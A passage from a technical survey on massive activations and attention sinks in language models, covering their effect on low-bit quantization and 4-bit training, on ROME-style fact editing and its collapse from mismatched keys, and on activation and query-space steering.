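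With static scales, excluding the sinks from both calibration and rounding reduced the error by up to 81.1% for keys and 68.2% for values. When each token had its own dynamic scale, the sinks did not affect other tokens.

Many cache methods keep only the first few tokens exact. This misses later sinks, such as one that Su and Yuan found at position 14 in a sample text. Their method finds sinks by detecting the massive activations that accompany them.

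Keeping sinks in full precision does not always help. *SoloQ* (2026) tried it in diffusion language models with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, and found little effect. It concludes that this protection is mainly useful when the cache has fewer than 4 bits.

PrefixQuant instead keeps massive activations out of the quantized computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues identified the tokens that spike most often in each model, processed them once in full precision and stored their keys and values at the start of every cache. The prefix is a full stop, a line break and the BOS token for Llama 2 7B, and only BOS for Llama 3 8B. These tokens occupy the positions where spikes normally form, so the text after them has almost none. In Llama 2 7B, the largest input to $W_{\text{down}}$ fell to about 0.07 and the error to 0.04.

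The squared error exaggerates the benefit because a few tokens with values in the thousands dominate it. Perplexity is a better guide. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, originally 6.14, as each step is added in turn. Weights and cache are quantized to 4 bits throughout.

| Method | 8-bit activations | 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 12.66 | 1,282 |
| + rotation | 10.88 | 24.98 |
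| + search for better scales | 9.08 | 11.70 |
| + prefix | 6.81 | 7.53 |
| + fine-tuning | 6.59 | 7.23 |

The prefix helps even more with static scales, where it lowered perplexity from 141.02 to 7.93 with 4-bit activations. Part of the gain comes from the search for better scales, which is more effective once the extreme values are gone.

*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes an earlier method that searches directly for a prefix to minimize the rounding error, then tunes that prefix. According to Chen and colleagues, searches of this kind can take 12 hours for Llama-3-8B, while theirs took 12 seconds for Llama 2 7B.

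Even with a prefix, 4-bit activations reduce accuracy more than easy tests show. Llama-3-8B's average on five commonsense tests fell only from 72.7% to 71.3%, but its MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 56.0%.

### Training a model without large spikes

The remedies so far leave the trained model's function unchanged, apart from rounding error. The alternative is to train a model whose activations are easier to round.

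Chen and Yao tested this with V-scale, the extra step that shrinks small value vectors during training. They quantized a normal model and a V-scale model to 8 bits and tested whether each could find a planted fact in a 2,048-token text. With a single static scale for all tokens, the normal model's accuracy fell to nearly zero in every version of the task, while the V-scale model still found many of the facts. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, gated attention also reduces the damage from quantization.

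This approach requires a new training run, so it cannot fix an existing model. V-scale also only reduces massive activations, and those that remain could still cause errors on a coarser quantization grid.

### Whether outliers still matter in newer models

Paglieri and colleagues argue that outliers now matter much less than they once did. They applied plain 8-bit rounding, with a separate scale for each token, to OPT-6.7B, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. Only OPT-6.7B got clearly worse. Command-R barely degraded despite being five times larger than OPT-6.7B, so they concluded that harmful outliers result from how a model was trained and not simply from its size.

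In another test, they used random punctuation instead of real text to calibrate a 4-bit weight quantization method. Again, only OPT-6.7B performed worse. The newer models still had one or two dominant outlier channels, but with smaller values.

This is good evidence that outlier features rarely prevent 8-bit quantization now. It is weaker evidence about massive activations, because a separate scale for each token confines their effect to a few tokens. Llama-3-8B passed this test, but its perplexity rose to 1,282 with 4-bit weights, activations and cache. *DuQuant* (2024) also cites work that found consistent massive outliers around $W_{\text{down}}$ in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

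The size of the spikes also varies between newer models. Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey of maximum activations found that the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks at 1,512, while Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar size, peaks at 35,328. The corresponding Qwen3.5 pair differs by a factor of 14. Two pairs are not enough to show that the mixture-of-experts design causes the difference.

They also rounded the activations of eight models to 8 bits, with one scale per layer, and compared the power of the signal with that of the error. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose activations are small, the signal had about 800 times as much power as the error (29.1 decibels). In most models with larger peaks, it had only 10 to 25 times as much (10 to 14 decibels). When they instead cut off the largest 0.1% of values, the ratio in most of these models fell below 0.4 decibels, so the error was almost as strong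 as the signal.

This measure does not directly show how much a model's predictions suffer. The spikes supply most of the signal's power, so cutting them off necessarily lowers the ratio sharply. For the same reason, the ratio can be 10 decibels even when nearly all the ordinary values are lost. Two Qwen3.5 models with low peaks also did much worse than the smallest one, so the peak alone does not determine the error.

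### Values too large for the format

Massive activations can cause numerical errors even in a model that has not been deliberately quantized. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent numbers above about 65,500. A larger result becomes infinity, and the next normalization step divides infinity by infinity. This gives "not a number", which spreads through the rest of the computation.

Owen and colleagues report that Gemma 3's activations exceeded the float16 limit, producing infinities when the model ran and invalid gradients during fine-tuning. They had to run their own Gemma 3 tests in 32 bits. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, even Gemma 3 4B peaked at 245,760, and Gemma 2 27B peaked at 157,696. Gemma 3 27B peaked at 696,320, more than ten times the float16 limit.

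The cause was a normalization step applied to the output of each layer's blocks, so sandwich normalization limits spikes only if its learned scales stay small.

The usual solution is bfloat16 (BF16), another 16-bit format, which has almost the same range as 32-bit numbers but fewer significant digits. Near 700,000, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 4,096 apart, so if a block adds 1,000 to a spike of 696,320, the sum rounds back to 696,320. This is probably harmless, since models use spikes as constants, but a small edit to a spike channel may have no effect.

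### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Developers now also use low precision during training, when outliers are still forming. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 8-bit floating-point (FP8) training was already widespread by September 2025. It also describes training in NVFP4, a 4-bit format whose only values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

NVFP4 limits the effect of outliers by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale. If the largest number in a block is 60, the scale is 10 and the smallest non-zero value the block can represent is 5, so anything below 2.5 in magnitude rounds to zero. But this rounding affects only the other 15 numbers in the block.

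NVIDIA's recipe adds further protection:

- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones, stay in higher precision.
- Hadamard rotations spread out the outliers in the inputs to the calculation of weight gradients.
- Gradients are rounded at random so that they are right on average. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise.

NVIDIA trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in this way. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end. The 4-bit model scored almost the same as the FP8 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (62.58% against 62.62%), but did worse at coding (56.7% against 59.5%). NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the difference in coding.

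The largest published 4-bit training run so far is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training raises the loss, NVIDIA switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained them further. The average gap in loss was below 0.4%. For the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not the scores on downstream tasks.

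Finished models can also do well in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 version of Nemotron 3.5 Super with the released NVFP4 version on 13 benchmarks. Both versions solved 52.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version lost about 0.15 points on average, and its largest loss was 2.4 points, on tasks in a computer terminal. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

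No one has yet shown that large models can train with every linear layer in 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques from several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the final loss was within 1.2% of full BF16 training for an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter model. With all layers in 4 bits, the smaller model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Short trials would have missed this failure, and the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

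Most of this evidence comes from hybrid models that replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which have no softmax. The 8-billion-parameter model has 24 Mamba layers and only 4 attention layers. Ordinary transformers may be harder to train in 4 bits because they have many more attention heads that need sinks.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax and linear attention during 4-bit training. The model with linear attention had milder outliers overall, but it still had extreme values within individual blocks, partly because its gates needed inputs as low as −120 to erase stored information. Replacing the softmax therefore removes one cause of outliers but can introduce another.

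Early in training, the outliers moved from channel to channel, but later they settled in a few fixed ones. Dong and colleagues could therefore find these channels periodically and add back what rounding had removed from them, much as LLM.int8() protects its outlier channels. This correction, together with higher precision for a few sensitive operations, reduced the gap in loss from 0.94% to 0.58% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

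Large activations can also accompany training problems that have little to do with the number format. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, residual stream norms in early layers began to rise after about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion. The loss began to climb at about 16 trillion. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, but going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate did. NVIDIA could not determine the cause.

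## Rewriting facts and retraining selected weights

Unlike pruning and quantization, fact rewriting and selective retraining are meant to change a model's behaviour. Both often target $W_{\text{down}}$, the matrix in which researchers have found super weights.

### A feed-forward matrix as a store of facts

The best-known method for rewriting facts is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, and then with the noise but one internal state reset to its value from the normal run.

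Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 restored 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward blocks restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

ROME therefore treats $W_{\text{down}}$ in one middle layer as a store of keys and values, which are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. A key $k$ is the vector of hidden-unit values at the subject's last token, and the stored value is the block's output, $Wk$. Inserting a fact takes three steps:

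1. Run the model on the subject after 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, and average the keys to get $\bar k$. The averaging helps the edit work in different contexts.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when the block outputs it, while keeping the model's general description of the subject much the same.
3. Change the matrix so that it maps $\bar k$ to $v_*$:

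$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top \bar k}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$ summarizes the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $\bar k$ gives exactly $v_*$.

### Two different keys in the released code

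Some ROME edits ruined the whole model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to a difference between the published formula and the released code. The code averages the key over prefixes in some places but uses the key of the bare prompt, $k_u$, in others:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - W k_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k_u}$$

This version still inserts the fact, because multiplying $W + \Delta_{\text{code}}$ by $k_u$ gives $v_*$. But its denominator combines two different keys and can be close to zero, which makes the change to the matrix very large. If the same key were used in both places, the denominator would be a squared length (weighted by $C^{-1}$), which is always positive.

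In a made-up case with two hidden units, let $C$ be the identity matrix and $\bar k = (3, 0)$. The denominator is 9 if the bare key is $(3, 0.5)$ and 0.03 if it is $(0.01, 2)$. For an unrelated key $(1, 1)$, the edit shifts the block's output by a third of $v_* - Wk_u$ with the first bare key and by 100 times that vector with the second.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, they asked why only certain facts trigger collapse. They compared edits known to ruin a model with 1,000 ordinary ones, all from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts for testing editing methods. The last three columns show perplexity before editing, the highest perplexity after any single ruinous edit with the released code, and the highest with $\bar k$ used throughout.

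| Model | Average denominator, normal edits | Average denominator, ruinous edits | Unedited | Released code | Consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,085 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909 | 51.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,575 | 33.20 |

In GPT-2-XL, the numerator was only about twice as large for edits that ruined the model as for normal edits. Dividing the average numerators by the average denominators gives a change to the matrix about 500 times larger for the ruinous edits, almost entirely because their denominators were much smaller.

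### Subjects that open the prompt

In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that ruined the model had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The bare key therefore came from the first token of the text, while the averaged key came from the same word later in a text. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of these prompts, the keys looked ordinary. The first tokens of prompts for harmless edits had equally unusual keys, so the token's position makes the key unusual, whatever fact is being edited.

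Consistent keys prevent the collapse, but the edit then usually fails on these subjects. In GPT-2-XL, it worked only 5.19% of the time. The formula explains why. With $\bar k$ throughout, the output for the bare key moves by only this fraction of the intended change:

$$\frac{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k_u}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top\bar k} \approx \frac{0.04}{9.60} \approx 0.4\%$$

(The 9.60 comes from normal edits, so this is a rough estimate.) The new fact is in the matrix, but a prompt that opens with the subject doesn't retrieve it.

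Yang and colleagues' remedy was to put a random prefix before the prompt at test time as well.

| Model | Edit works, no prefix | Edit works, with prefix | Paraphrases, with prefix | Paraphrases, normal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5.19% | 100% | 16.88% | 41.88% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% | 32.94% | 50.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.65% | 91.27% | 29.37% | 46.73% |

The test is favourable because the prefixes came from the set used for editing. Even so, the edits carried over to paraphrases much less often than normal edits did. The remedy also requires adding text before every affected prompt.

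Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed that the opposite choice also prevents collapse. They made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J and measured how often it preferred the new answer to the old one. It did so 62.4% of the time with the released code, 97.9% with the averaged key throughout and 99.9% with the bare key throughout. The averaged key did slightly better on paraphrases (96.2% against 94.1% for the bare key). If first tokens all have similar keys, using the bare key for a subject in first position may also make the new value appear at the start of unrelated texts, a problem these averages would hide.

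### Whether massive activations explain the collapse

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse after the edits that made GPT-2-XL and GPT-J collapse. Their tokenizers place a BOS token before the text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the BOS token, all three models collapsed too.

Yang and colleagues did not establish why first tokens have unusual keys. Massive activations are a plausible reason, but this is inferred from separate studies, and the team did not test it. After normalization, a spike token is nearly the same vector in every text, so a feed-forward block should give it nearly the same hidden-unit values each time.

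GPT-2-XL fits this account, since GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token. Yang and colleagues measured how far keys in the layer that ROME edits lie from their common centre, and found an average distance of 0.578 for first tokens and 13.895 for later ones. The two groups were about equally spread out until layer 8, after which the spread of the first-token keys fell rapidly.

The rare collapses of Llama-2-7B fit this explanation even better. Only 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact edits made the model collapse, and in all of them the subject ends in a full stop. Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the first full stop or line break in a text, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding a BOS token does not change this. In a prompt without a prefix, the subject's full stop can be the first in the text and would then have a massive activation. The example prefixes that Gupta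 and colleagues (2024) list all end in a full stop, so after one of them the subject's full stop is at least the second and should not have a massive activation. The keys with and without a prefix would then differ in the way that makes the denominator small.

Mistral-7B also has massive activations at full stops, but the same 21 edits left its perplexity almost unchanged, at no more than 52.19 compared with 51.75. The BOS token may explain why. Oh and colleagues found that when the input starts with a BOS token, the massive activation occurs there instead of at the full stop, so the subject's full stop should have an ordinary key.

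Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the account:

- First-token keys did not draw together in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, as an appendix by Yang and colleagues reports. If they left BOS in place and measured the first word after it, the account predicts exactly this. If they removed BOS, the result contradicts the account, at least for Llama-2-7B, where almost any first token spikes. The appendix does not say which they did.
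- Mistral-7B collapsed without BOS when the subject came first. Sun and colleagues list the first token among its spike tokens, but Oh and colleagues found that the first word does not spike there.
- Position also matters in GPT-2-XL. When Yang and colleagues gave the first token the position embedding of the second, average perplexity after the ruinous edits fell from 19,878 to 1,398, which is still a collapse.

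The same swap did not help in GPT-J or Llama-2-7B. These models use rotary positions, which have no effect on a first token because it can attend only to itself. The swap therefore could not have changed that token's key.

The first objection is also somewhat weaker because the collapse only requires first-token keys to be nearly perpendicular to the averaged key, as measured with $C^{-1}$, and they need not resemble one another. A direct test would record whether the subject's full stop spikes in each of the 21 prompts, and whether the denominator returns to normal when an earlier full stop spikes instead.

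### First tokens in newer editing methods

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and does not have the small denominator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its update for a single fact with residual $r = v_* - Wk$ as the left side of this equation. A standard matrix identity gives the right side:

$$\Delta = r\,k^\top(kk^\top + C)^{-1} = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{1 + k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

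The denominator is now at least 1 for any key. A single edit can therefore no longer explode for the reason that ROME's did.

The newer methods still don't handle a subject in first position separately. *SUIT* (2025), for example, takes the key from the subject's last token and averages it over various prefixes, as ROME did. Collapse is unlikely, but the edit could still fail when the subject opens the prompt in a model that runs without a BOS token, as Qwen models do by default.

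In models that attend in both directions, the first token is less unusual. Yang and colleagues found no difference between the keys of first and later tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, which attends this way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to LLaDA-8B worked at least 97.5% of the time when written at the subject's first token instead of its last. In a left-to-right language model, the last token is the only one in the subject that has access to the whole name.

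BOS tokens can also distort measurements of an edit's success. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, at first got scores near zero for Gemma-2-2B, partly because the tokenizer put a BOS token before each target answer, so the code read the probabilities at the wrong position. After they corrected this, edits still succeeded only 45% of the time. They suspect the cause is the RMSNorm that Gemma 2 applies after each feed-forward block, which rescales whatever the edit adds. Their failed edits on Phi-3 are less informative because the unedited model already gave the false answer the higher probability 46% of the time, which suggests a problem with the test.

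### Thousands of edits

Repeated edits degrade a model even when they don't cause sudden collapse. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that the edited matrices grow out of proportion to the rest of the model. The edited layers then contribute more to the residual stream, which makes the model more likely to output the new facts, a side effect they call "importance hacking". Because of RMSNorm, a larger contribution from one layer shrinks the contributions of the others, much as a spike does.

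*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits with ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the model and add an amplified signal that draws the attention of later layers. Removing typically under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of edits that were not used to choose which weights to remove.

Liu and colleagues derived how fast the edited matrix can grow. If every edit ignores the earlier ones, the bound on its norm rises in proportion to the number of edits $t$. If each edit also protects the keys of all earlier ones, the matrix to be inverted grows with every edit, so edit number $i$ can add at most an amount proportional to $1/i$. The sum is at most

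$$\frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i} \le \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t)$$

where $C_r$ and $C_k$ are the largest sizes of residuals and keys, and $\alpha$ measures how well the keys cover all directions. After 10,000 edits, the factor $1+\log t$ is only about 10.

Their own method keeps the bound constant. It stores running sums over all edits and revises the earlier changes with each new edit, so the result is the same as inserting all the facts at once. The match is exact only if the layers are edited independently.

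They made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B in this way. The model still gave 91.3% of the new answers, but only 49.0% when the prompts were paraphrased. Its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. On unrelated prompts, the score for keeping the original answer was 8.8%, but it had already been only 11.3% after 1,000 edits.

The edited layers, 4 to 8, include the step-up block that Sun and colleagues (2026) identified in Qwen3-8B, so thousands of edits changed the matrix that creates the model's massive activations. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th edit, the norms of layers 6 and 7 grew by only about 5%. If Qwen3-8B depends on its massive activations as Llama 2 does, the steady scores suggest that they remained after the edits.

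AlphaEdit, a widely used method from 2025, is meant to protect existing knowledge by allowing only changes that don't affect the outputs for a sample of stored keys $K_0$. If $P$ projects onto the directions orthogonal to those keys, then $PK_0 = 0$, and a change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves their outputs unchanged. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample gives only an approximate projection, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. It also cites work showing that the resulting error accumulates over successive edits.

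Suresh and Hariharan confirmed AlphaEdit's published success rates after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. In Llama3-8B, the success rate was 99% after 2,000 edits, 49% after 5,000 and 69% after 10,000. The model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. GPT-J's success rate also fell, to 48% after 5,000 edits, but was back at 98% by 10,000, and they could not tell whether this recovery was real. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. They made one edit at a time, while Suresh and Hariharan used batches of 100, which may explain part of the difference.

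Editing can also damage a model's writing without lowering the usual success rate. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models produced incoherent text even when their success rates matched the published ones. A fault in the released text generator explained some of the incoherence, but the problem persisted after they replaced the generator.

Another approach rescales what goes into each edit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that several of the longest-lasting editors share one step. They join each key with the gradient at the block's output into a vector $z$, then normalize every entry with the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of all edits so far:

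$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Without this step, the editors' performance collapsed immediately. With it, edits worked better once earlier edits had made the running averages more accurate. The step also stops a few channels with very large values from dominating the update. This should help in models with outlier features, although Ma and colleagues explain the step's benefits in terms of gradients.

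### Training only the super weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* tested whether super weights, which can ruin a model when deleted, are the best ones to retrain. It trained only the largest weights of two OLMo models on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The comparison runs included low-rank updates (LoRA), which train two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and add their product $BA$ to a frozen matrix, so that all the entries of that matrix change together.

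| What was trained | Trained values | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in $W_{\text{down}}$ | 4,096 | 64.18% | – |
| Low-rank update to $W_{\text{down}}$ | 1.31 million | 68.77% | – |
| Low-rank update to attention | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

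Training the largest weights reduced both models to chance performance, while training the same number of random positions improved the smaller one. Training few weights is therefore not a problem in itself. Each of the two comparisons within $W_{\text{down}}$ comes from a single run, and both used only OLMo-1B.

The paper attributes the collapse to changing a super weight while the rest of its row and column stay frozen, which breaks the relationship between them. A simpler explanation is the step size. Adam-type optimizers move all weights by roughly similar amounts, but a super weight multiplies a very large hidden-unit value. A step of 0.001 changes the output by 0.1 if that value is 100, but by only 0.0001 if it is 0.1. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a much lower one might have prevented the collapse.

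The experiment also provides less evidence about super weights than the paper's title suggests. Deleting two weights is enough to ruin OLMo-1B, but even the smallest run trained 100, and most of those may not matter much individually. The low-rank update to $W_{\text{down}}$ could also change the super weights, and it gave the best result for OLMo-1B. Changing a super weight is therefore not necessarily harmful if the rest of the matrix can change with it.

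## Steering activations

Fact rewriting changes a model's weights permanently. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, so an engineer can switch it off or change its strength at any time. At a chosen layer, the activation $h_t$ of token $t$ becomes

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lambda r$$

where $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. The usual way to get $r$ is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average over examples that don't. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, add the vector at every token of the prompt and the response, which is a common choice. The vector is the same everywhere, but its effect depends on the length of the activation it joins.

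### The same vector at two kinds of token

The numbers in this example are made up. An ordinary token has 4,096 channels, each with a value of about 1, so its length is about 64. The spike token, from the earlier example, has two channels at 1,000 and the rest at 1. The steering vector has a length of 32 and is perpendicular to both tokens. After the vector is added to each token, RMSNorm rescales both sums to a length of 64.

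| Token | Length before steering | Length after steering | Change in direction | Steering component after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 71.6 | 26.6° | 28.6 |
| Spike | 1,415.7 | 1,416.1 | 1.3° | 1.4 |

The same vector has an effect about 20 times weaker at the spike token. Steering at all positions therefore changes the ordinary tokens strongly but leaves the sink's key and value almost unchanged, so the heads that rely on the sink still have it. Turning the spike token by 26.6° as well would require a vector of length 708. Ordinary tokens would then consist almost entirely of the steering vector, with a cosine of 0.996 to it.

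Setting $\lambda$ as a fraction of the typical activation length can make the steering vector too strong if a spike token inflates the estimate of that length. In a 100-token text where 99 tokens have activations of length 64 and the other is a spike token, the root-mean-square length is 155. A vector scaled to that length would be 2.4 times stronger than intended.

Steering before the spike has formed is riskier, because the first token still has an ordinary length. If that length is 64 and the token's cosine with the direction that triggers the spike is 0.5, its component along that direction is 32. A steering vector of length 32 pointing the opposite way would cancel this component, and no spike would form. Cheng and colleagues note that steering usually works best in the middle layers. Most of the models discussed so far form their spikes before those layers.

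All of this follows from the arithmetic of RMSNorm, not from measurements of steered models. For instance, a real steering vector may not be perpendicular to the spike channels.

### Steering the queries

Some methods steer inside the attention heads instead of the residual stream. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, which adds a vector $r_q$ to every query of a head. (This is a different Luo from the one who studied BERT.) The attention score of token $i$ for token $j$ changes from $z_{ij}$ to

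$$\tilde z_{ij} = z_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r_q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores. Only differences between keys matter, so token $j$ gains or loses ground against token $m$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; r_q\cdot(k_j-k_m)$$

A sink's key is nearly the same in every text, so a fixed $r_q$ shifts the sink's score by nearly the same amount each time. In the earlier example, a sink led 999 other tokens by 10 points and received 96% of the attention. If steering cuts the lead to 7, the sink's share drops to 52%, and the head, which had been switched off, gives the other tokens 11 times as much attention as before.

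Luo and colleagues tracked where attention goes on ordinary tasks such as maths and reading. For each head, they defined a focus set as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking answers, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case. They argue that steering harms general ability because attention shifts from informative tokens to uninformative ones.

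They do not discuss the sink, but their focus set often includes it. The set must hold at least 80% of the attention, so it includes any token with more than 20%, and therefore every sink that meets Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 80% of their attention on BOS. If the instruction-tuned version is similar, BOS alone makes up the focus set in nearly half of its heads.

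So part of the measured loss of attention may come from sinks, which carry no information about the text. If so, steering would do harm by activating heads that should be idle, as well as by drawing attention away from useful words. Some of the errors look like missed words. One maths question gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, and the steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. But noise from the activated heads could also make the model miss a number in the prompt. Measuring the lost attention separately for the first token and for the rest of the focus set would help distinguish the two effects.

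### Removing the harmful part of the vector

Luo and colleagues first tried to remove every component of $r_q$ that changes the relative scores. This also removed most of the steering effect, even when they took out only the directions that account for 20% of the variance in the keys. Query-space steering works only by changing attention, so a vector that left attention unchanged would do nothing.

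Their method, SKOP, protects only the balance between the focus set and the other tokens. It has three steps:

1. On 4,000 ordinary examples, take pairs of a focus token $a$ and another token $b$, and average the products of their key differences:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big]$$

2. Find the eigenvectors $U$ that account for 90% of $\Sigma$, and remove them from the steering vector: $\tilde r_q = (I-UU^\top)\,r_q$.
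3. Use $\tilde r_q$ in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the balance most, and $r_q$ in the others.

In a head whose focus set is mainly the sink, nearly all the differences $k_a-k_b$ point from ordinary keys to the sink's key, so the projection should preserve the sink's lead in attention over ordinary tokens. Luo and colleagues also chose not to subtract the mean difference before computing $\Sigma$, because it is one of the strongest directions. A sink with a constant key would produce a strong mean difference like this, although other focus tokens could also contribute.

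To check that the projection does more than weaken the vector, they steered only those 20% of heads, using different parts of the vector. They steered towards truthfulness and measured general ability as the average accuracy on a commonsense test and GSM8K.

| Part of the vector | Truthfulness | General ability | Cases losing at least 10 points of focus attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
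| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The part of the steering vector that SKOP keeps provides most of the steering and causes about a fifth of the damage. When both parts are scaled to the same length, the removed part steers almost as well but causes far more damage.

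Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduces the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven and retains over 95% of the steering effect. Averaged over the four ability tests in their tables, the loss falls from 32.9 points to 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a factor of about eight, and from 32.2 to 7.0 for Gemma-9B-IT, a factor of 4.6. The 95% figure is well supported for Llama, but the tables are inconsistent for Gemma. Ordinary query steering has a power-seeking score of 1.93 in one table and 2.61 in another, while SKOP scores 2.25 in both.

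SKOP also made the false claims of missing information rare. On 100 GSM8K questions, Llama made them in 11% of its answers with ordinary query steering, 1% with SKOP and none without steering. Accuracy was 53%, 70% and 75%, respectively.

Steering did more damage in longer texts. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks and asked it to find a planted fact. With 1,000 tokens of context, ordinary query steering had almost no effect on retrieval. With 16,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%, while SKOP lowered it to 88.2%. We would expect this from the softmax. When a token's lead over its competitors falls from 10 points to 7, it gets 52% of the attention if there are 999 competitors but only 10% if there are 9,999, whether the token is a sink or part of a planted fact.

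### Steering the residual stream

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict this account. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B through the residual stream, both towards refusing and towards complying. While each steered model ran, they blocked one route at a time and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared.

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
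|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 8.8% |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on value vectors | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2% |

Refusal steering therefore works mainly through values and feed-forward blocks. It barely needs the attention pattern to change.

One reason is that the vector is present at every token. Leaving out RMSNorm's learned scales, its direct contribution to a head's output at token $i$ is

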